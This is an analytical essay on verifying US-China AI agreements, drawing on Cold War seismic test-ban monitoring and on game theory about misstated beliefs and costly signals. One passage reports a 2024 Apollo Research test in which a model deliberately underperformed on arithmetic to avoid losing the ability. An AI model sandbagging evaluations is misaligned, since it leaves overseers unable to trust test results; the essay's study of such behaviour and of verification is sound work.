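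The trials revealed faults that would not have shown up in a design on paper. In 1991 the four centres each worked out where and when seismic events had happened, then compared their lists. Only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins were on all four lists, according to the progress report of the Conference on Disarmament (1991). More than half of the signals the stations reported did not match any known event. About half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small European quarry blasts but covered Africa and South America poorly. The group concluded that a real system should have a single centre.

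Politics determined much of the group's pace. Until the mid-1980s the Soviet delegation wanted to move in small steps, and for years its experts stayed away from workshops outside Geneva. That changed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In July 1986 the Soviet ambassador backed wider use of waveforms, and in May 1987 a Soviet delegation visited Norway's monitoring stations.

When treaty negotiations began in 1994, the conference told the negotiators to take the group's work into account. They based their list of 50 main seismic stations largely on the third trial and adopted the group's proposal for 120 auxiliary stations with slight changes. The United States later gave the Arlington centre's software to the treaty organisation in Vienna.

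Monitoring under the treaty also relies on sound waves in the air and sea and on traces of radioactivity. Governments had much less shared experience with those methods, so experts had to work out during the negotiations what the methods could achieve. Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, called seismic monitoring the best developed of the four methods and gave the group much of the credit. Still, the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999, so a well-tested monitoring system was not enough to win over the treaty's opponents.

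### Why rivals could use the results

Governments could recheck one another's conclusions because they shared the recordings. Keeping raw data proved useful in 1992, when the newspaper *Izvestiya* revealed that Soviet scientists had set off a nuclear explosion of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979. No published earthquake list included the explosion, but Norwegian scientists found its signal in their 1979 automatic detection records. Their instruments had picked it up from 2,200 kilometres away.

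Each country also ran its own stations, and the waves from a Soviet explosion reached Norway whether or not the Soviet Union cooperated. For years some Americans had suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in a 1974 treaty. In 1988, in a project separate from the Geneva group, the two superpowers checked how to interpret the waves by each letting the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. The yields were similar, but one Norwegian station recorded a magnitude of 5.1 for the American explosion and 6.9 for the Soviet one, because the rock beneath Nevada absorbs much more of the energy. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the dispute over yields then ended.

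The group also kept to a narrow question. The Conference on Disarmament (1986) recorded that in March 1986 some delegations wanted the group's work to reflect the needs of a test-ban treaty, while others replied that this was outside its technical responsibilities. By 1991 the group had still not tackled how to tell an explosion from an earthquake, which governments would need to know. Even under the treaty, the Vienna centre locates events and lists those that do not look natural, but leaves each government to decide whether one was a nuclear test. This keeps the centre out of accusations between states, though it also means a government without good seismologists has to rely on somebody else's judgment.

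For AI, the equivalent of a waveform would be a complete record of what a model did during a test, including the instructions and tools it had. The equivalent of the instrument would be test software that both governments had examined and could run on their own computers. The joint body would report whether a model had completed, for example, three of four specified research tasks, and would leave governments to debate what that meant.

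### Who takes part in AI's scientific bodies

The broadest survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but endorsed no policy. Stephen Clare, a lead writer, told China Daily that the original idea was to "build a shared evidence base". Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one. Governments can use the report to see where scientists agree, but it summarises existing research and contains no new measurements for them to check.

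The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members and Bengio as one of two co-chairs. The United States voted against the members' appointment in the General Assembly in February 2026, although the panel includes both Americans and Chinese. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's first report, published in July, put the American share of computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The report also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year, so an annual report would give poor warning of new capabilities.

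National institutes come closer to what the seismologists did, because they test models themselves. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It also belongs to an international network of institutes formed in 2024. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model to see how differences in method affected the results. China does not belong to the network. In July 2026 a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their testing resources, so the United States and China may end up with separate sets of tests.

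Scientists from both countries do meet unofficially. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others agreed on "red lines", including one that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Such meetings have mainly produced joint statements.

| Body | Chinese role | American role | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
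| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Government nominated an adviser | Government declined to back it | Survey of research |
| UN scientific panel | Experts are members | Experts are members, but the government voted against their appointment | Annual report |
| Network of national institutes | Not a member | Member | Joint tests of models |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists attend unofficially | Scientists attend unofficially | Joint statements |

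None of these brings official Chinese and American testers together to examine the same model. The two governments' dialogue might eventually do so, since Bessent said it would cover testing before release.

### Why AI is harder to measure

A foreign government can download an openly released model and test it without permission. CAISI did this with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, and it is the nearest thing in AI to recording a distant explosion. But the model that matters most for takeoff may be an unreleased one that a company uses for its own research. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the American government up to 30 days' access before release. The order gives Beijing no access, and even Washington may see a model only after it has been doing research inside the company for months.

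A model may also do worse on a test than it could. In 2024 the British organisation Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test, along with a document saying that a score above 50% would lead their developers to remove that ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 34%, compared with 99% when it had a reason to do well. Briefly training a model on the task can bring out hidden ability, but this requires deeper access to the model. AI testers therefore have to worry about concealment by the developer, its government and possibly the model, whereas inspectors under the test ban had to worry about governments that muffled explosions.

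In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside. Researchers can examine an AI model's inner workings but cannot yet draw conclusions about its dangers that all experts would accept.

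Secrecy creates a worse problem, because the raw data that would make a test believable are also valuable to a rival. Full records of a leading model's work would show what it can do and could help a competitor train an imitation. If testers publish the tasks, developers can train models to pass them, and some tasks involving weapons or cyberattacks are too dangerous to publish. Daley adds that even a series of narrow reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. He wants testers to measure how much a rival could learn by making repeated requests and combining the answers with other information.

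The two governments could keep the full records in a joint facility and let both teams of testers examine them there. That would give up some of the openness that made seismic data useful, because outside scientists could not redo the analysis.

### From a test score to a decisive lead

Even if all these problems were solved and both governments accepted an AI test score, they would still have to decide what it meant. A seismologist could convert a seismic magnitude into a yield, but could not show whether a secret test of that yield would shift the nuclear balance. Even within the US government, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed about that in 1965.

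With AI there are more steps. A system must be able to do advanced research, that ability must produce a large lead, and the lead must give its holder power that rivals cannot counter. Suppose two governments both think there is a 50% chance that a new system has the research ability. If it does, the first government puts the chance of a large lead at 80%, and the chance that such a lead would be decisive also at 80%. The second puts them at 30% and 10%. Multiplying the three probabilities puts the chance of a decisive lead at 32% by the first government's estimates and 1.5% by the second's.

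A joint test then proves that the system has the ability, and the two governments' estimates double to 64% and 3%. If both governments chose by expected value in the earlier three-standard example, the first would move from the 80% standard to the 95% standard, while the second would still choose the 50% standard. The test leaves them further apart on inspections, even though they agree completely about it.

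Other experiments could narrow the gap. Researchers could compare teams working with and without the new system to measure how much it speeds up their work, or let it attack a copy of a well-defended computer network. But no experiment can show how a nuclear-armed government would respond to a rival pulling ahead, so Fearon and those who think a lead would be decisive could accept every test result and still disagree.

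The second government is therefore unlikely to accept a trigger just because the test is scientifically sound. It would have to expect AI to fail the test, or get something in return.

### Joint tests in short cycles

The joint tests Daley proposes would mostly check whether monitoring systems work, which avoids some of the difficulty of measuring AI itself. The two sides would first agree on threat models, which describe what a cheat would try and with what resources. Agencies, AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and independent scientists would then test what each system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They would disclose who paid for the tests. For sensitive tests, a panel that both governments trusted would keep the methods secret but release the conclusions.

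He considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model because it took two decades and could build on existing arms-control institutions. AI would need short cycles, and the parties could revise the methods each time. The cycles might begin as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, so scientists would not have to wait for a treaty or even for permission to work together.

One exercise might use planted violations, much as the superpowers used explosions of known size in 1988. A team would run a forbidden training job at a declared data centre, and the monitors would try to find it. If the monitors found every planted job, the two states could be 95% confident that the system met the 50% detection standard after five trials, the 80% standard after 14, and the 95% standard after 59. A single miss would raise the last figure to 93 trials. A strict standard therefore takes longer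 to prove and also costs more to run, though teams could hold many trials at once.

The result would apply only to the tricks that the team tried. Neither government would want to show its rival its best method of concealment, so joint trials would probably make detection look easier than it is. Independent teams could partly correct for this if they were free to invent their own evasions. Trials at declared sites would also provide little evidence about hidden ones, which are a larger worry in both the MIRI draft and Plan A.

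### What a trigger could use now

An adaptive standard set today could use tests of openly released models, because American and Chinese scientists can run the same model separately and compare every step. It could also use estimates of chip stocks, which outsiders can check. Daley regards computing power as a warning sign, not a measure of capability. For example, models can gain abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run that inspectors could notice.

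A standard could not yet rely on measurements of the best unreleased models or of how much those models speed up research inside companies. Developers have some of that information, and their governments may get more of it, but a rival has no good way to check what they report.

Governments could allow for this blind spot by tightening inspections sooner. In the earlier example, where AI's effect on research doubled every six months and tightening took six months, the threshold was a fivefold speed-up. That assumed inspectors could test the best models as soon as they existed. If the best model both sides can test is six months behind, the threshold has to fall to 2.5-fold, and if it is a year behind, to 1.25-fold.

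So a leader that kept its best models from foreign testers would face stricter inspections sooner. It could earn a higher threshold for those inspections by letting a joint team test the models under tight security, which it might prefer to admitting more inspectors to its data centres.

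## Negotiators who misstate their beliefs: models from the 1960s and AI positions today

Two governments can use joint tests to learn what an AI system does, but not what the other believes a secret lead would be worth. For that, each has to rely on what the other says, and each may gain by misstating its own belief. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency funded early mathematical work on this problem in the 1960s, when American and Soviet negotiators met repeatedly in Geneva without knowing how many weapons the other side had.

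### Using a secret without giving it away

The agency hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, in 1964. Robert Aumann, a mathematician on the project, said in *An interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart, 2006) that he and Michael Maschler decided to treat the talks as a game that the same players repeat many times. The Soviets might learn something about the American arsenal from each American proposal and use it in later rounds. According to the publisher's summary of Aumann and Maschler's collected reports, neither side knew what it would gain from a given agreement. Governments negotiating over AI are similarly unsure what they would gain.

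Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives one of their small games as two tables of numbers, which can be read as an inspection problem. A state can do useful secret work at only one of two sites, north or south, and each is equally likely to be the useful one. The state knows which site is useful, but the inspector does not. Each round, the state works at one site and the inspector visits one, then each learns where the other went. The state scores 1 if it worked at the useful site while the inspector was at the other, and 0 otherwise.

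In a single round, the state should go to the useful site, where it will score ½ on average. But the inspector then knows which site matters and can visit it in every later round, so the state never scores again. If the state instead chooses a site by coin toss each round, it averages ¼ a round for as long as the game lasts. Both plans average a total of ½ after two rounds, so the state does better by ignoring what it knows if the game lasts three rounds or more.

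Hiding the secret is not always best. In a second game, the rival cannot use the secret to harm the state, so the state should act on it openly. In a third, the rival has one reply that holds the state to 0 if the rival knows the truth, and another that does so if the rival knows nothing. The state should then pick a course of action that matches the truth with probability ¾ and stick to it. The rival is then only 75% sure of the truth, and neither reply works well.

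| Game | Average score if the state reveals everything | If it reveals nothing | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites | 0 | ¼ | Reveal nothing (¼) |
| Harmless secret | 0 | −¼ | Reveal everything (0) |
| Perfect and safe replies | 0 | 0 | Reveal part (1) |

Aumann and Maschler found a general rule for such games. Let p be the probability that the rival assigns to one version of the facts, and u(p) the average score of a state that reveals nothing more. The most the state can secure in the long run is the largest possible value of

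λ₁u(p₁) + λ₂u(p₂) + …, where λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … = p

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the beliefs the state might leave its rival with, and each λ is the probability of leaving it with the corresponding belief. In the game with two sites, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is highest at the starting belief of ½, so any disclosure leaves the state worse off. The second equation requires the rival's average belief to stay where it started, so a state that bluffs can make a rational rival more worried in some cases only by making it less worried in others.

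Aumann summed up the work by saying that "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it". In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of the collected reports, Sorin notes that over n rounds the informed side's average payoff per round can exceed its long-run value by at most a constant divided by √n. AI talks may allow only a handful of rounds before the technology changes, so a government could gain quite a lot by exploiting a secret early.

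*Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies games in which the secret itself may also change. The rival's knowledge gradually goes out of date, and the informed side alternates between hiding the secret and revealing it. These games seem closer to the AI case, where a government's private estimate of how much its best models speed up research might be obsolete within months.

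These results all apply to pure conflicts, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In treaty talks both sides can gain, and a government may want its rival to know the truth but be unable to convince it. According to Sorin, the last of the reports describes cases where players cannot cooperate, though both would benefit, because they lack information, distrust each other and could cheat.

### Why a government cannot simply ask

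In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both the losses of war. Suppose two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure it would win, neither will accept less than $80, so no division satisfies both. They could find a bargain by comparing what they know, but each wants a larger share and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight.

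Fearon then lets one state announce its position before the other makes a demand. If some announcement led to a milder demand, every government would make that announcement, whatever it thought. The other state therefore learns nothing and makes the same demand as before. In July 1914, for example, the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

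Sometimes a government cannot convince a rival of its strength without weakening itself. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better intelligence and a good plan of attack, but explaining the plan would have helped the Russians defeat it. A country with a large AI lead would face the same trade-off if it tried to prove that lead to a rival.

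Fearon distinguishes such secrets from honest disagreement, in which people have the same information but reach different answers because the problem is complex. Disputes about takeoff probably involve both. Opening a laboratory to a rival might reveal the secrets without resolving the honest disagreement. Claims about muffled underground nuclear tests, by contrast, concerned how rock behaves and could be checked with an explosion.

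Even rivals who are honest about their beliefs may fight because they cannot bind themselves to a bargain. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post that applies his article to a race for superintelligence, puts more weight on it.

### Who gains by saying what

A government that wants something other than an accurate verification standard has a motive to misstate how decisive it thinks a lead would be. The motive depends on whether it is ahead or behind:

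| Speaker | Why it might say a secret lead would be decisive | Why it might say the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | It wants no treaty, so it demands checks that nobody can provide | It wants to keep inspectors out of its sites, or to cheat under a lax standard |
| Follower | It wants access to the leader's sites, or no treaty | It wants to cheat under a lax standard |

A government might also say any of these things because it believes them. People usually trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest, but any of these statements could serve the interest of the government making it.

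Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that the follower believes a lead can be decisive. A follower that believes this always says so, and one that does not believe it still makes the claim 80% of the time because it wants to see the leader's data centres. When the leader hears the claim, it should raise its estimate that the follower believes it from 50% to only 56%. If a follower that did not believe it always made the claim, the estimate would stay at 50%.

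Misstatement also undermines Savage's group rule from the earlier three-standard example. For each standard, the rule finds the most that any government would give up by its own estimates, and it picks the standard where that sacrifice is smallest. If the leader puts the chance of a decisive lead at 3% and the follower puts it at 10%, the rule selects the 50% detection standard. The follower would slightly prefer the 80% standard and can get it by claiming that the chance is 14%. The follower gains about one unit from the lie, and the leader loses three. Such a small exaggeration would be almost impossible to expose.

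### What officials have said and what their countries have built

President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The White House called its AI plan that July "Winning the Race", though it also used the plan to instruct officials to test leading models for national security risks.

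Chinese leaders talked more about cooperation and control that year, along with self-reliance. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January against disorderly competition between countries. In April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for China to become self-reliant in it. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July.

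Shortly before the United States and China set up their AI dialogue in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said that fear of catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' meeting. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the United States asked the G20 not to govern AI.

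Both countries were building AI infrastructure quickly throughout. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House that they planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The next month Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years. Direct government spending was smaller. China set up a state-backed AI fund of 60 billion yuan, and the Pentagon gave four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the UN panel's figures, the largest American AI supercomputers together had about five times the computing power of China's.

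None of this shows what either government thinks about decisive leads. A country that expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, would still want many data centres. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead could be decisive, but some supporters of such sales argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Most of the spending is also private, although a rival may not see much difference. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

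### Signals that cost something

Fearon thought a government could make a statement informative by tying it to a sacrifice that an insincere government would be unwilling to make. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could use such signals to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead to destroy their independence. Their models are about intentions, not beliefs about takeoff, but a rival cannot observe either.

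In their games, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only State A knows which. It sends a signal, after which State B decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side c. If State B waits, State A gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploiting it is worth V to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The four games differ in when State A pays for its signal:

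| Signal | Example | When State A pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Spending money on a public gesture | At once, whatever it does later |
| Instalment cost | Maintaining a costly programme | Later, whatever it does |
| Tying hands | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Only if it exploits its advantage |
| Reducible cost | Assets held by a third party | At once, with a refund if it holds back |

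Sunk and instalment costs never separate the two types. Suppose c is 10 and V is 100. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the attack, whereas an aggressive state would accept up to 110, because it also wants to reach the point where it can dominate. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state is far more than the restrained state would accept.

Tying hands and reducible costs can work, but mostly by changing what an aggressive state does. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100, neither type breaks it, and State B can refrain from attacking without learning which type it faces. The two types behave differently only if the penalty is at least 110 and an aggressive state dislikes leaving its advantage unused at least as much as it dislikes war. The aggressive state then refuses to promise, which reveals its type, and State B attacks it.

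The same problem arises with a fee for joining an AI pause. In the main example of Gan's "agreement clock" model, an honest government gains 1.5 units from the pause compared with an open race. If inspectors have only a 20% chance of finding a covert project, a government that plans to cheat expects to gain 1.76 units, so it would pay a higher fee than the honest one. Willingness to fund inspectors or equipment is therefore weak evidence of honesty until detection is good enough to deter cheating anyway. A deposit that a government forfeits if inspectors catch it cheating would be stronger evidence.

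Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. But a state with a decisive lead might take them back by force, and losing chips that look enormously valuable today could matter little to a country that AI has made much richer.

A restrained State A may also turn aggressive when its government changes. If State B puts the probability of this at p, it will attack when p exceeds c divided by B's loss from domination. With a loss of 100 and c at 10, any probability above 10% is enough. The formula assumes that the promise would not restrain the new government. A penalty greater than V would still restrain it, unless the new leaders valued dominance more than the old ones did.

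A rival is easier to reassure when it is uncertain about several things at once. Suppose State B puts the chance that a decisive lead is possible at 50%, the chance that State A will get one at 50%, and the chance that State A would then exploit it at 50%. The overall risk is 12.5%, just above the 10% at which State B attacks. Signals that lowered only the last figure, to 30%, would reduce the risk to 7.5%, even though State B would still be far from trusting State A. Patell and Guest consider this uncertainty more realistic than a rival that is sure of the worst, and they suggest combining several weak measures, such as congressional limits on first strikes and AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty.

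Some signals could make matters worse. For example, tighter oversight of secret weapons programmes might reassure a rival, but it might also make the rival suspect that new AI-designed weapons are on the way.

### Menus and rules agreed early

A government could offer a rival a choice of terms instead of asking what it believes. In the three-standard example, a follower that puts the chance of a decisive lead at 70% would gain 40.5 units by moving from the 50% standard to the 95% standard, while one that puts it at 3% would lose 18.6. Suppose that a look at the leader's secrets is also worth 30 units to either follower. Both would then ask for the strict standard if the leader wanted nothing in return. If the leader required a concession worth 40 units, perhaps on trade, only the follower that really feared a decisive lead would agree.

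To set that price, the leader has to know what its secrets are worth to the follower. If those secrets were worth 70 units instead of 30, the insincere follower would gain 51.4 from the strict standard, so it would be willing to pay 40 for it.

A leader that plays down the danger could face a similar choice. It might get the looser standard only by accepting terms under which it would lose 100 units if AI research suddenly accelerated. A leader that puts the chance of this at 3% expects to lose 3 units, and one that secretly puts it at 60% expects to lose 60. If the looser standard is worth 20 units to the leader, only the first would sign. But a leader that expects to be too powerful by then to be held to the terms might sign as well.

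Choosing from a menu also reveals information, as in Aumann and Maschler's games. A leader that turned down the contingent terms would show its rival that it expected a fast takeoff, and the rival might respond by racing harder. To avoid this, the leader might choose the option meant for someone sceptical of a fast takeoff and accept the loss.

Governments could avoid part of the problem by agreeing on a rule before either knows who will lead. Suppose inspections harm the leader six times as much as the follower, as in the earlier example with unequal secrets, and both governments put the chance of a decisive lead at 70%. A government that knows it will lead prefers the 80% standard, and one that knows it will follow prefers the 95% standard. If each has an even chance of leading, both prefer 80%. A government that exaggerates to gain access to its rival's laboratories then runs an equal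 risk of having to open its own.

This does not address a government that plans to cheat whether it is ahead or behind, or one that wants no treaty. It also comes late for the United States and China, because one of them already leads. If the leader had a 90% chance of staying ahead, its expected burden under the 80% standard would be 44 units, compared with 48 if it were certain to lead, so it would have almost as much reason as before to play down the danger. The two governments could agree on a rule that starts several years from now, when their positions are harder to predict, but a fast takeoff might be over by then.
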